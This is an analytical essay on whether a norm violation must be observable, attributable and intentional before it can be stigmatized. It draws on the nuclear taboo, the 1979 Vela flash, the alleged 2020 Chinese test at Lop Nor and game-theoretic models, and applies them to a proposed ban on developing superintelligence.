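# Observability, attribution and intent as preconditions for stigmatizing a violation

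## What it means to stigmatize a violation

To stigmatize a violation is to treat it as a mark against whoever broke a shared rule, so that others condemn the act and the violator loses standing. Scholars of international politics use the idea to explain why governments follow some rules that no court or police force can enforce. It matters for artificial intelligence because some politicians and researchers now want a rule against building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. With no world police to enforce it, such a rule would depend heavily on disapproval. One line of argument holds that disapproval only works when people can see the violation, attribute it to someone and tell that it was intentional. Whether that is right, and whether AI could meet these conditions, depends a good deal on how the terms are defined.

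### Norms, taboos and stigma

A norm is a standard of proper conduct shared by a group of actors, whether or not it is law. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, the political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) tie the standard to actors "with a given identity". Surgeons, for example, are held to standards that do not apply to plumbers. For Finnemore and Sikkink, a norm differs from a habit because it involves an "ought". Usage has since become looser, and according to *What Isn't a Norm?* (2019), scholars of international relations now rarely define the word.

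Nobody can observe an "ought" directly, so Finnemore and Sikkink look for evidence of it in what people feel they must justify. When the United States gave reasons for keeping land mines in South Korea, it showed that it recognized an emerging norm against them, since without the norm it would have had nothing to justify. They also distinguish whether a norm exists from whether actors obey it. A rule that some actors break may still be a rule, and the disapproval that follows a breach is one way to recognize it.

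A taboo is a norm so strong that people treat breaking it as nearly unthinkable rather than merely disadvantageous. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005), a study of the unwritten ban on using nuclear weapons first, defines a taboo both objectively and subjectively. Objectively, it prohibits something dangerous, people expect awful or uncertain consequences if anyone does it, and a bright line separates doing it from not doing it. Subjectively, it is a taboo because people believe it is, and as that belief hardens they take the prohibition for granted. Since Tannenwald identifies the taboo with the belief rather than the behavior, a long period in which nobody does the prohibited thing is little proof of a taboo by itself, because perhaps nobody wanted to do it.

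Stigma is shared condemnation that marks the actor as deviant and lowers its standing. The word comes from the Greek for a mark cut or burned into the skin. Adler-Nissen (2014), in *Stigma Management in International Relations*, takes the modern concept from the sociologist Erving Goffman and divides stigmatization into four steps: others pick out and label a difference, they attach a stereotype to the label, they separate "us" from "them", and the labeled party loses status and suffers discrimination. The steps may happen in sequence or all at once, and the process may stop before the last one. The Corruption Perceptions Index, which ranks countries by how corrupt people think they are, labels countries and affects how much aid they get, but Adler-Nissen does not count a low rank as full stigma.

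Legal punishment differs from stigma because it needs an authority with the power to judge, and it can leave a reputation untouched. Few people shun a neighbor over a parking fine. Deterrence by threat is different too, because whoever makes the threat need not think the act wrong or persuade anyone else that it is. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), under which states would threaten to sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance. One state with good spies and capable hackers could do this alone. Stigma needs an audience that agrees the act is wrong, which is much harder to assemble. In practice the three overlap, and governments that want to stigmatize a rival usually impose sanctions as well.

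### How states carry a stigma

Adler-Nissen calls the states that try to impose a stigma the "audience of normals". This audience forms, or fails to form, separately in each case. Her three main examples show how far the accused can influence the outcome.

West Germany accepted its stigma. After the war the Allies treated all Germans as pariahs, and until June 1945 General Eisenhower's rules forbade soldiers to speak even to German children. West German leaders sought acceptance from their accusers rather than friendship with the other defeated nations, and the country joined the European Coal and Steel Community in 1951 and NATO in 1955. From the 1980s political and cultural elites confronted the Nazi past in public, with memorials, museums and a long quarrel among historians. By 2007 Germany and Poland had almost switched positions. When Poland's prime minister argued that his country would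 have more votes in the European Union if the Nazis had not killed so many Poles, other members scolded Poland for living in the past.

In early 2000 the far-right Freedom Party, whose leader Jörg Haider had praised Hitler's employment policies, entered Austria's government, and the fourteen other EU members froze official contacts. At one summit the leaders skipped the usual group photograph because several of them did not want to stand next to the Austrian chancellor. The European Commission said it would cut working relations only if Austria breached the EU treaties, so the fourteen were stigmatizing Austria even though no one had established a legal offense. Austria's leaders "rejected" the stigma in Adler-Nissen's sense, insisting that they still belonged to the European community of values rather than defying its norms. Within seven months a committee that the fourteen had appointed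 concluded that the sanctions had strengthened the Freedom Party, and the fourteen backed down.

Cuba's government treated its stigma as a source of pride, which Adler-Nissen calls counter-stigmatization. The United States imposed an embargo from 1960, engineered Cuba's expulsion from the Organization of American States in 1962, and began to penalize foreign companies that traded with the island in the 1990s. In response, Canada, Mexico and the EU made it illegal for their own citizens to comply. In 2009 the UN General Assembly condemned the embargo by 187 votes to 3, the eighteenth such vote in 18 years. In Adler-Nissen's reading, the United States had made itself the transgressor.

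A later study of Russia and the West, *Stigmatisation in international relations*, adds "stigma evasion" to these three responses. In Adler-Nissen's account, a state's response depends on whether it shares the norm and on what resources it has. Very powerful states may feel able to ignore shaming. This caveat matters for AI because the actors best placed to attempt superintelligence are great powers and very rich firms. Adler-Nissen writes about states and leaves other actors to future research, so applying her account to companies extends it beyond what she studied.

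Austria's coalition was formed publicly and deliberately, and everybody knew who had formed it. The stigma still collapsed, because the audience split over whether condemnation was legitimate. An open, attributable and deliberate act is therefore not *sufficient* for lasting stigma; the accusers also need moral authority that others accept. Openness, attributability and intent might still be *necessary*, as the Austrian kind of response suggests, because a state can say "we respect this rule and we did not break it" much more easily when the facts are unclear.

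### Three conditions, and who knows what

Suppose the members of a community garden agree, in a drought, that nobody will use a hose.

Observability is whether others can tell that the forbidden act took place. It fails, for example, when watering is banned but someone waters her beans at midnight and the soil looks dry again by breakfast, so no one learns of the violation.

Attribution means tying an act to the actor responsible for it, on evidence others accept. Suppose a shared water tank is found empty one morning and forty people hold a key to the tap. The breach is plain, but the group can't tell who is responsible, so it blames no one or blames someone who was already unpopular. Even a member who saw the culprit may still fail to convince the rest if everyone knows the two have been feuding for years.

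Intent is what the actor aimed at or knowingly accepted, as others judge it. For example, a hose might run all night on a plot whose owner everybody can name, and the owner might say that the timer jammed. If the others believe him, they will probably think he was careless, which is less serious than contempt for the rule. If it turns out that he knew the timer was faulty and left it connected, his excuse is weaker, because he knowingly accepted what happened. Observability, attribution and intent are all matters of degree, since people can suspect or half-believe something and later change their minds.

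Stigma also depends on how widely a violation is known. A spy agency may have photographs, intercepts and an informant, and be quite certain that a rival has broken a rule, while the public knows nothing. Its government can protest in private or resort to sabotage, but it cannot expect strangers to condemn what they have never heard of, and it may keep quiet to protect the informant. Kurt Waldheim enrolled in the SA, the Nazi storm troopers, in 1938, but the public learned of it only in 1986, after he had served as Secretary-General of the United Nations. Even then, disclosure did not settle his standing in Austria. Adler-Nissen reports that his rejection of guilt confirmed many Austrians in the view that they bore no responsibility for Nazi crimes.

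A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A fact can be widely known without meeting this standard. In a classroom example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student arrives knowing that the instructor will be late, but each may think she is the only one who knows. Once one of them says so aloud, each knows that the others know.

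That distinction changes what people do. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, two people at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not their own, so both already know that at least one person is messy. The cook announces this and says he will ring a bell repeatedly until everyone who is messy has wiped their face. At the first ring nobody moves. Each diner then reasons that if their own face were clean, the other would have seen only clean faces and wiped at the first ring, so their own face must be messy too. At the second ring they both wipe. With $k$ messy diners the same reasoning takes $k$ rings. The cook told the diners only what they already knew, but they could not have started this reasoning without his announcement.

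Stigma plausibly works in a similar way, though the encyclopedia does not discuss it. Shunning a powerful state hurts a government that does it alone, so each government wants some assurance that others will join in. A satellite photograph published by one government could therefore matter even if every rival intelligence service already had a copy. Publishing it also makes it harder for anyone to keep pretending not to know.

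### What would count as a violation in AI

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model, often on thousands of chips over weeks or months. The chips work through enormous amounts of data and adjust the model's internal numbers, usually called weights, so that its outputs improve. What comes out at the end is a file of those numbers. Compute is computing power, and for training people count it in FLOP, single arithmetic operations. Ten thousand chips that each sustain $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second for 90 days perform about

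$$10^4 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \times (7.8 \times 10^6) \approx 3 \times 10^{25} \text{ FLOP.}$$

Twice as many chips would reach the same point in half the time. Hendrycks and colleagues compare AI chips to uranium, as the input that states would need to control.

In that context, a "violation" could mean at least three things, and much of the later argument depends on which one a speaker means.

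The first possible violation is exceeding a limit on compute. This violation is defined by a quantity, so the developer's motives hardly matter. A related draft bill from March 2026 (U.S. Senate, 2026) would put a moratorium on building new AI data centers. It would limit the buildings available for future training, but not the size of any particular training run. Its preamble quotes an earlier call for AI laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, a model from 2023, and to make that pause "public and verifiable".

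A rule could instead forbid building a system with certain abilities. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's summary of their bill, defines the forbidden system as one that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. It also includes any system capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. The first criterion sets the bar well below the usual meaning of superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues, for instance, reserve the word for AI "vastly better" than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If ordinary products arguably fall under the definition,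 a breach stops looking exceptional and becomes harder to stigmatize, whatever the bill's merits. A developer may also discover what a model can do only after training it, so "we did not know" is sometimes true.

The broadest rule would forbid seeking superintelligence at all. A statement backed by the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others, and also quoted in the Senate draft, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and strong public support. Under such a rule, a bid for superintelligence, meaning a project by a firm or state that aims to build it, is itself the offense, even if it fails. Whether a project breaks the rule would then depend mostly on intent, since two laboratories could carry out the same training run and only the one aiming at superintelligence would have done wrong.

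No binding international ban on developing superintelligence exists today. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) describes bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. Sanders and Casar introduced the US bill in September 2026 (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). It has not become law, and even if it did, a worldwide ban would still have to be negotiated. World leaders at the United Nations called for restraint that same month. Responding for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, Aguirre welcomed the calls and said that the situation required practical solutions (*Statement*, 2026). The norm is therefore still only proposed. A laboratory that announced a bid for superintelligence tomorrow would offend many people, but it would not break a rule that governments have jointly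 accepted.

There are three competing views of that proposed norm. Some people think the conditions are necessary, because people cannot hold a breach against an actor unless they can see it, attribute it to someone and judge it deliberate. They think AI development is too opaque, too commercial and too widely shared among firms for people to do any of these things. Others think norms are sturdier than this and can outlast violations that actors hide or deny, partly because a government that lies about a breach still treats the rule as one it should have kept. A third group may accept that the conditions matter but thinks AI already meets them well enough, since an attempt at superintelligence requires huge data centers and the companies involved are often quite open about what they want to build.

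## The view that stigma needs a visible, attributable and deliberate act

The best evidence for this view comes from nuclear weapons. If a government dropped a nuclear bomb on an enemy's army, the world would know within hours, few people would doubt who had done it, and hardly anyone would believe it was an accident. Governments also treat the use of nuclear weapons as one of the worst things a state can do. People who hold this view think condemnation is so certain because a breach would leave so little to argue about. There would be much more to argue about if a state secretly tried to build superintelligence.

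### How nuclear use acquired its stigma

The three conditions did not produce any stigma at first. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki openly and deliberately, and about 86 percent of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the bombings. Tannenwald argues that people had to build the taboo against using nuclear weapons afterwards, partly against the wishes of the US government.

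She begins with how weapons were sorted into categories. President Truman refused to give the armed forces custody of atomic bombs and in 1946 put them under a civilian commission. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" as a class that included atomic bombs and lethal chemical and biological weapons, separate from all other weapons. Poison gas was an encouraging precedent, since armies had used it widely in the First World War but did not use it in the Second.

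Public protest came next. By July 1953 scientists had detected strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear explosions, in animal bones and milk products. From 1954 a movement of scientists, churches, pacifists and housewives spread across North America, Western Europe and Japan, and taught the public to think of the bomb as a kind of poison as well as an explosive. Fallout helped the campaigners because radioactive material from a test in the Pacific could end up in the milk people drank at home.

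John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told the National Security Council in 1953 that "somehow or other we must manage to remove the taboo" on nuclear weapons. For several years he argued in public that small nuclear weapons were much like other arms, while the military built them into its plans. By May 1957 he had concluded that world opinion would not yet accept their use in local wars, and he warned that the United States would be cast as a ruthless military power, as Germany had been. The nuclear powers suspended testing in 1958 and banned tests in the atmosphere in 1963. In the 1960s and 1970s, arms control treaties and new US policies made the taboo part of routine government business. Dean Rusk, secretary of state under Kennedy and Johnson, later wrote that a country that used the bomb would have worn "the mark of Cain" for generations.

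Tannenwald calls a violation of the nuclear taboo "a very public event" and contrasts it with child abuse, which abusers and institutions can keep secret. She offers this publicity as a reason why the taboo is fragile. The community of states is small, all of it would be watching, and it has few ways to stop one breach from becoming a precedent. Publicity therefore exposes the violator to condemnation but also puts the rule itself at risk.

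Her other remark concerns intent. She thinks that if terrorists or an outcast state used a bomb, or if one went off by accident, other nations could treat the event as an aberration and be more revolted than before. The hard case is a deliberate, reasoned use by a major power such as the United States. This partly fits the view, since audiences would care a good deal whether the act was intended. But it also means that the taboo is least certain to survive the clearest violation.

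### A difference in kind

In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, the economist Schelling (2005) explains why the line is where it is. By the end of the Eisenhower years, engineers could make nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. Some military planners thought these small weapons should be exempt from the taboo, which they believed applied to weapons on the scale of Hiroshima. But "size was no excuse from the curse", as Schelling puts it, and the taboo covered the small weapons too.

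Schelling reports two arguments for refusing the exception. Some people simply felt that anything nuclear was different, and thought the question hardly worth answering. Others argued that once an army has used a small nuclear weapon there is no obvious place to stop, so the only stable limit is to use none at all. Critics opposed the neutron bomb, which was designed to kill with radiation while doing comparatively little damage to buildings, for this second reason. They feared that generals would find it easy to use, and that its use would blur the "firebreak" between nuclear and conventional war. In the 1970s some engineers proposed generating clean electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in caverns. Schelling saw experts unanimously dismiss the idea without argument, as if nuclear explosions should be considered bad even when they were beneficial.

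In a puzzle of Schelling's, several people sit apart and each write down a limit on the use of nuclear weapons, winning a prize only if all their answers match. Someone who writes "no use at all" has a fair chance of matching the others, while someone who writes "nothing above two kilotons, at sea, after a warning" has almost no chance, however sensible the proposal is. Governments deciding whether to condemn an act face the same problem. Each needs to know what the others will count as a breach, and they can all reach the same answer without consulting one another if the test is whether the weapon was nuclear.

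Other limits in war work this way. During the Korean War the United States did not bomb air bases in China, on the understanding that Chinese raids started from North Korea. So Chinese aircraft that had taken off in Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on the way to their targets. Schelling thinks one company of American infantry would look like a deeper involvement in a war than $5 billion worth of fuel, ammunition and spare parts.

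A violation is harder to stigmatize when it differs from permitted conduct only in degree. Suppose a treaty limited training runs to $10^{26}$ FLOP. A run of $1.1 \times 10^{26}$ would break it and a run of $0.9 \times 10^{26}$ would not, yet the two would use similar chips and produce similar models, and an outsider would struggle to feel that only one of them was an outrage. People can enforce a limit of this kind, as they do with speed limits, but they use radar guns and fines, and few drivers are shunned for driving at 75 where the limit is 70.

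Schelling was explaining restraint in war rather than blame, so he supports the view only indirectly. He also thought that a determined government could wear such a line away. He suggests that Dulles wanted to use atomic bombs to relieve the French at Dien Bien Phu in 1954 partly to make later use acceptable. Tannenwald adds that people created the line between nuclear and conventional weapons and then had to defend it each time someone developed a smaller bomb.

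### The view as a formula

The view becomes easier to examine as arithmetic. Let $C$ be the cost to a violator of full condemnation. Someone contemplating a violation should then expect a stigma of

$$E = P(\text{seen}) \times P(\text{attributed} \mid \text{seen}) \times P(\text{judged deliberate} \mid \text{attributed}) \times C.$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Each probability is conditional on the step before it, so the steps need not be independent.

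The following numbers are invented. Set $C$ at 100. For a nuclear detonation in war, suppose the chance that others see it is 0.99, the chance that they then attribute it correctly is 0.99, and the chance that they judge it deliberate is 0.95. The expected stigma is

$$0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.95 \times 100 \approx 93.$$

For a secret training run, suppose the three chances are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.3:

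$$0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.3 \times 100 = 9.$$

None of the three chances for the training run is negligible, but multiplied together they reduce the expected penalty by more than nine-tenths. A government that valued the forbidden prize at 50 would forgo the bomb but start the training run. Making only one of the chances certain would not deter it. If spies made it certain that others would see the run, the expected penalty would rise only to 18. Perfect attribution alone would raise it to 15, and perfect knowledge of intent alone to 30. Raising all three chances to 0.8 would give 51, just enough to deter. On these numbers, a country that wanted a rule against superintelligence to deter violations would have to work on all the conditions at once.

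However, multiplying the factors assumes the point in dispute, that each condition is necessary, because the product is zero if any factor is zero. The formula therefore assigns no condemnation to a violator whom people catch but believe to have been merely reckless. Suppose instead that such a violator receives 40 points of condemnation. The chance of that outcome for the training run is $0.5 \times 0.6 \times 0.7 = 0.21$, which adds 8.4 points and nearly doubles the total to 17.4. The same correction adds only about 2 points to the detonation. People who think norms can outlast hidden or denied violations reject the multiplication, while those who think AI projects are already open enough can accept it and reject the low numbers.

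### Fear of retaliation

Another objection is that stigma has little to do with why nobody has used nuclear weapons since 1945. A nuclear attack may provoke nuclear retaliation, and even against an enemy without nuclear weapons it would set a precedent the attacker might regret. On this account, governments have held back mainly out of prudence. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose version of the objection Tannenwald answers, calls non-use a "tradition" rather than a taboo.

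The objection is especially strong here because retaliation also depends on seeing an attack and knowing who launched it. Even if non-use does rest on visibility and attribution, it is hard to tell from the nuclear record whether they discouraged attacks through the prospect of stigma or of retaliation.

*Nuclear Shibboleths* (Goddard and Larkin, 2025) reviews the surveys that have tried to separate the motives. Press, Sagan and Valentino asked Americans about a hypothetical nuclear strike on al-Qaeda and found that norms constrained them only weakly. People preferred conventional weapons when all else was equal, but would support a nuclear strike if it worked better. Later surveys found much the same among the French, British and Israeli publics, with support falling as expected civilian deaths rose. Carpenter and Montgomery reran the original experiment with changes and found that norms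 against targeting civilians did restrain Americans significantly. That result is stronger evidence for a moral norm protecting civilians than for a nuclear taboo, since a rule about civilians would permit a nuclear strike on a fleet at sea.

These surveys bear on $C$, the formula's term for full condemnation. If much of the audience would approve of an effective strike, $C$ is lower than it would be if everyone condemned the strike.

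Tannenwald replies that leaders described the restraint as a taboo and felt obliged to observe it. Schelling's reply is stronger. He accepts that fear of retaliation kept the United States and the Soviet Union from attacking each other, but points out that the United States also held back in Korea and Vietnam, and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, against enemies without nuclear weapons. He says the inhibition was such common knowledge in Afghanistan that nobody even seems to have considered breaking it. Fear of setting a precedent or of an enemy's patron might explain some of these cases. It is hard to explain Dulles this way, because he wanted the freedom to use nuclear weapons, had no reason to invent an obstacle to it, and complained about the obstacle for years. Survey respondents who approve an imaginary strike don't face the disgrace he feared. Stigma probably did restrain some leaders,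 though nobody can say how much of the 93 it accounts for.

### The flash of 1979

Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, so there is no breach of the taboo to check the figure against. Tests come closest, but they fall under a separate rule. The United States carried out 1,054 tests by 1992 without breaking the taboo on use. A 1963 treaty banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and underwater. A comprehensive ban followed in 1996, but it has still not come into force, although 178 states have ratified it, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), an analysis from the German security institute SWP. The two rules support each other to some extent. Schelling thought the best argument for the comprehensive ban was that it would deepen the revulsion against use.

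Open nuclear tests are visible, attributable and deliberate. According to Tannenwald, India's tests of May 1998 shocked the world. In August 1999, India's government announced that it would never use nuclear weapons first. Cases in which nobody could agree on what had happened are more instructive.

From 1963 the United States launched Vela satellites to watch for nuclear explosions. A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere gives off a brief, intense flash and then a longer one. The National Security Archive's *The Vela Incident* (2006), a collection of declassified files, records that Vela satellites had detected 41 of these double flashes before September 1979, and that later data confirmed all were nuclear detonations. On 22 September, Vela 6911 detected another double flash from somewhere in a 3,000-mile-wide area that included the southern tip of Africa, the Indian Ocean and the South Atlantic.

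That record made a test very likely, but there were grounds for doubt. The satellite carried two light sensors, and the ratio between their readings of the second flash did not match those from earlier detonations. The satellite was ten years old and more than two years past its design life. Aircraft found no radioactive debris, and seismic records provided no useful evidence. Scientists thought they had found fallout in New Zealand rain, but this was a false alarm.

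Official opinion split. In October a CIA panel judged the signals consistent with a nuclear explosion (Burr and Cohen, 2016, *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event*). The following May, a White House panel under Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, concluded that the signal was probably not nuclear. The panel thought it more likely that a small meteoroid had struck the satellite and knocked loose particles that caught the sunlight. Analysts at the Defense Intelligence Agency put the chance of a single meteoroid producing such a signal at less than one in a hundred billion, though some other glitch that nobody had thought of could still have been responsible. Most of the agencies and laboratories whose reports have become public leaned towards a test. In October the physicist Richard Garwin offered odds of two to one in favour of an explosion, but he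 then joined Ruina's panel and signed its opposite conclusion.

It was even less clear who was responsible. President Carter wrote in his diary that day that it was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing". By February 1980 he was writing that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had done it. Krzyzaniak (2019), in *Double Flash*, concludes by elimination that it was Israel, arguing that the established nuclear powers had no need for a small secret test at sea and the other candidates could not have managed one. He also reports later work by De Geer and Wright, who rejected the meteoroid theory and found that radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep was consistent with a detonation on that date. The case against Israel has grown stronger over forty years but remains unproven.

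Politics, rather than doubt, may have kept Washington quiet, as the government had strong reasons not to find a culprit. Israel had ratified the 1963 treaty, so an Israeli test would have violated it, and US law would have required sanctions. The peace treaty that Carter brokered between Egypt and Israel had been signed only six months earlier. His science adviser, Frank Press, asked the Ruina panel whether the signal might be natural or a false alarm, and left the question of responsibility outside its remit. A senior State Department official told Leonard Weiss, a Senate aide, that his reputation would be destroyed if he kept calling the event a test. Jack Varona of the Defense Intelligence Agency called the panel's report a "whitewash, due to political considerations", citing underwater sound recordings that he thought unique to nuclear shots at sea.

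In August 1977, Soviet and then US intelligence spotted what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa's Kalahari Desert. Diplomatic pressure followed quickly, and South Africa denied planning a test. In October 1979, when officials still thought South Africa the likeliest culprit, they were already discussing possible UN sanctions. Suspicion was apparently enough to begin planning against a state that was already an outcast. Naming Israel would have hurt Carter far more. The doubts about whether a test had occurred were real, but he also needed them. If an aircraft had brought back fresh fission products, no panel could have blamed a meteoroid, and the sanctions law would have been hard to avoid.

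This complicates the formula because its probabilities depend partly on whether the government with the best evidence wants others to believe that evidence, and not just on satellites and sensors. Governments sometimes conceal one another's violations for their own reasons.

### The Lop Nor allegation

In the second case, the United States was eager to accuse China. On 6 February 2026, Thomas DiNanno, a US undersecretary of state, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had tried to hide it. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) describes this as Washington's first direct accusation that China had violated its obligations as a signatory of the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

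The public evidence is a faint tremor that a seismic station in Kazakhstan recorded at magnitude 2.75. It came from the direction of the Chinese test site at Lop Nor, about 450 miles away. Brumfiel (2026) reported in *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* that Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Robert Floyd, who heads the organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network, said the network had detected two very small events twelve seconds apart. The network can detect explosions of roughly 500 tons of TNT or more, and these events were far below that, so he could not assess their cause with confidence. Seismologists at NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation, thought the wave pattern could fit an explosion, but they had a weak signal from a single station and could not rule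 out an earthquake.

Testers can make an explosion look smaller by setting it off in a large underground cavity, which is called decoupling. SWP reports that the State Department estimated the observed yield at 10 tons. Decoupling in hard rock cuts the apparent yield by a factor of about 20 to 40, so the real yield could have been 200 to 400 tons. The highest factor recorded in a salt dome is 70, which would make the real yield 700 tons. Experts disagree about the site's geology. Rodgers and Bermudez, in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, consider the site suited to decoupling because it lies in a salt lake, while Liang notes that China's earlier tests there were in granite or other rock. SWP adds that a collapsing cavern would produce a second, delayed signal, which might explain the twelve seconds.

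Rodgers and Bermudez compared satellite photographs of the northern tunnels from March 2020 and from three days after the alleged test, and saw no significant change. They note that the test could have taken place elsewhere on the large site, or left no trace visible from above. SWP also finds the evidence inconclusive, but urges Germany to take the suspicion seriously because Beijing has given no convincing alternative explanation. It says continued silence would be strong grounds for concluding that China had tested. That puts too much weight on silence, since governments keep a lot of lawful work at weapons sites secret.

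The ban on testing also rests on a difference in kind. An experiment violates it if it produces a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. The United States has performed 34 experiments since 1992 that use plutonium but stop short of such a reaction, and the treaty allows them. Liang reports that the negotiating parties all understood the prohibition in this way. Rodgers and Bermudez say that the treaty left "nuclear test" undefined and that the exact boundary is technically hard to fix. Either way, a seismometer hundreds of miles away cannot distinguish permitted experiments from prohibited ones at very low yields. Schelling's argument therefore also has to require that observers can tell which side of the line an act falls on. They can tell whether a weapon used on a battlefield is nuclear, but they cannot tell from a distance whether a very small experiment in a tunnel produced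 a self-sustaining chain reaction.

China's intent is also uncertain. It might have wanted a new warhead design or a safer one. Rodgers and Bermudez also raise the possibility of an accident, and recall a US safety test in 1957 that unexpectedly produced a yield of 500 tons. SWP replies that an accident is plausible only if the event was isolated, whereas Washington alleges a continuing program. A specially dug cavern would show that China meant to hide the experiment, but not that it meant to produce a chain reaction.

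China calls the accusation "completely groundless" and a pretext for the United States to resume its own testing. The reply is somewhat persuasive because President Trump had announced in October 2025 that US testing would resume, and DiNanno mentioned that announcement just before he accused China. Yeaw would not tell Brumfiel whether the US government had evidence beyond the seismic readings, and any evidence it keeps secret cannot convince other countries.

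The two cases are useful to compare because the United States had reasons to overlook a test in 1979 and reasons to allege one in 2026. Neither suspect has faced anything like general condemnation for the alleged test. In August 2026, six months after DiNanno's speech, SWP was still advising the German government to press China for greater transparency. The evidence is weak in both cases, which favors the view. But other governments may also have wanted to avoid a quarrel with a large trading partner, and the public record does not show how many would have spoken up if the seismic signal had been unmistakable.

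On 30 September 2026 the US National Nuclear Security Administration set off chemical explosives underground to improve detection of low-yield nuclear explosions, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear blast* (2026). Trevithick (2026), in *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally*, connects the experiment with the kind of hidden testing China is alleged to conduct. Better detection would make it harder to dismiss a real explosion as an earthquake, but a government that suspects Washington of wanting a pretext would still prefer data from another source.

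## The view that a norm can survive hidden and denied violations

People who think norms can survive hidden and denied violations argue that a government that lies about breaking a rule leaves the rule intact. They see value in how China responded when the United States accused it of a secret nuclear test. China denied having tested, although it could have replied that the comprehensive ban is not in force and that it was free to test. Some of them go further and argue that a norm may last longer if certain violations never become public.

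### What a denial concedes

In October 2013, Richard Price, a political scientist who wrote a history of the taboo on chemical weapons, argued that the first large chemical attack in 25 years was strengthening the taboo. The sarin attack, near Damascus two months earlier, had killed about 1,400 people. Both sides in Syria's civil war denied using chemical weapons. Price took this to mean that neither could admit using them and still expect to be accepted as a legitimate member of the international community. He took the idea from Kratochwil and Ruggie, who argued in 1986 that a norm can survive a violation, depending on how the violator justifies the act and how others respond.

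A shoplifter might claim that she paid for a coat, or that shops have no right to charge for coats. Only the second claim, if anyone believes it, makes it easier for the next person to steal. Price draws a similar contrast. He thinks the Bush administration damaged the taboo on torture more than Syria damaged the taboo on chemical weapons, because many governments might be willing to follow the American example.

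A false denial is decent evidence that the audience holds the norm, but almost no evidence that the liar does. Burglars deny burglary to stay out of prison, whether or not they are ashamed, and Syria's government had a similar reason to deny using chemical weapons, because it faced the threat of American missiles. But that threat existed only because other governments cared about chemical weapons. Price points out that 100,000 deaths from ordinary weapons had not moved any country to meaningful action.

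Price also does not think denial is enough to keep a norm alive. In April 2017, just after a US missile strike on Syria, he wrote for Good Authority that norms depend on punishing violators. He called the weak response to earlier chlorine attacks a "serious failure" that had no doubt encouraged President Bashar al-Assad to continue.

### How exposure can weaken a norm

Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare* (2018), challenge the common belief that exposing violations always strengthens a rule. They begin with sociologists such as Erving Goffman, who noticed that hidden deviance helps preserve the impression that nearly everyone obeys a rule, an impression that often leads people to obey it themselves. Moore and Tumin wrote in 1949 that a system of norms "may suffer more from knowledge of violations than from the violations themselves".

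A taxpayer who learns that half her street cheats may conclude that her neighbors value honesty less than she had assumed, and that they would not think much worse of her for cheating too. Carnegie and Carson call this the pessimism mechanism. It requires people who obey partly for the sake of appearances, and such people exist. *The Two Faces of Opposition to Chemical Weapons* (2022) used three list experiments, a survey method that lets people reveal a view without stating it outright. Between 10 and 17 percent of Americans misstated their views on using chemical weapons when asked directly. They might speak more freely if they learned how many others shared their views.

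Carnegie and Carson's other mechanism is threat. Unlike a neighbor's tax fraud, a neighboring country's secret nuclear weapon endangers those nearby. A government that learns of the weapon may want one of its own, even if it still believes that the rule is good and that most countries keep it.

### An enforcer, a violator and an onlooker

Carnegie and Carson model the argument as a game among three states. An enforcer wants as many states as possible to follow the rule. A potential violator may gain a lot or a little from breaking it. An onlooker will follow the rule if the potential violator does, but will break it in self-defense if it knows the potential violator has broken it.

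The violator moves first. The enforcer's spies see what the violator did, but the onlooker sees nothing. If there was a violation, chance determines whether the enforcer can punish harshly or only mildly. The enforcer either publishes its evidence or hides it, at a small loss to itself. After publication, the violator can give up and escape punishment, or carry on and accept it. The onlooker moves last. If the enforcer has published, the onlooker knows everything; otherwise it knows only that nobody has published anything.

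The enforcer reasons backward to find its best move. If exposure and punishment would make the violator give up, it should publish the evidence, because the onlooker then has nothing to fear. It should also publish if the onlooker would obey anyway, since hiding evidence would make the enforcer worse off. It should stay silent only when the violator would not give up and the onlooker would break the rule only if it learned of the violation.

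The onlooker's reasoning can be put in a line of algebra. Let $w$ be what it loses by breaking the rule, $g$ what it gains at home, and $d$ the extra security it gets from matching a rival that has also broken the rule. Let $\mu$ be the chance, given the enforcer's silence, that a violation is being hidden. The onlooker obeys when

$$g + \mu d < w.$$

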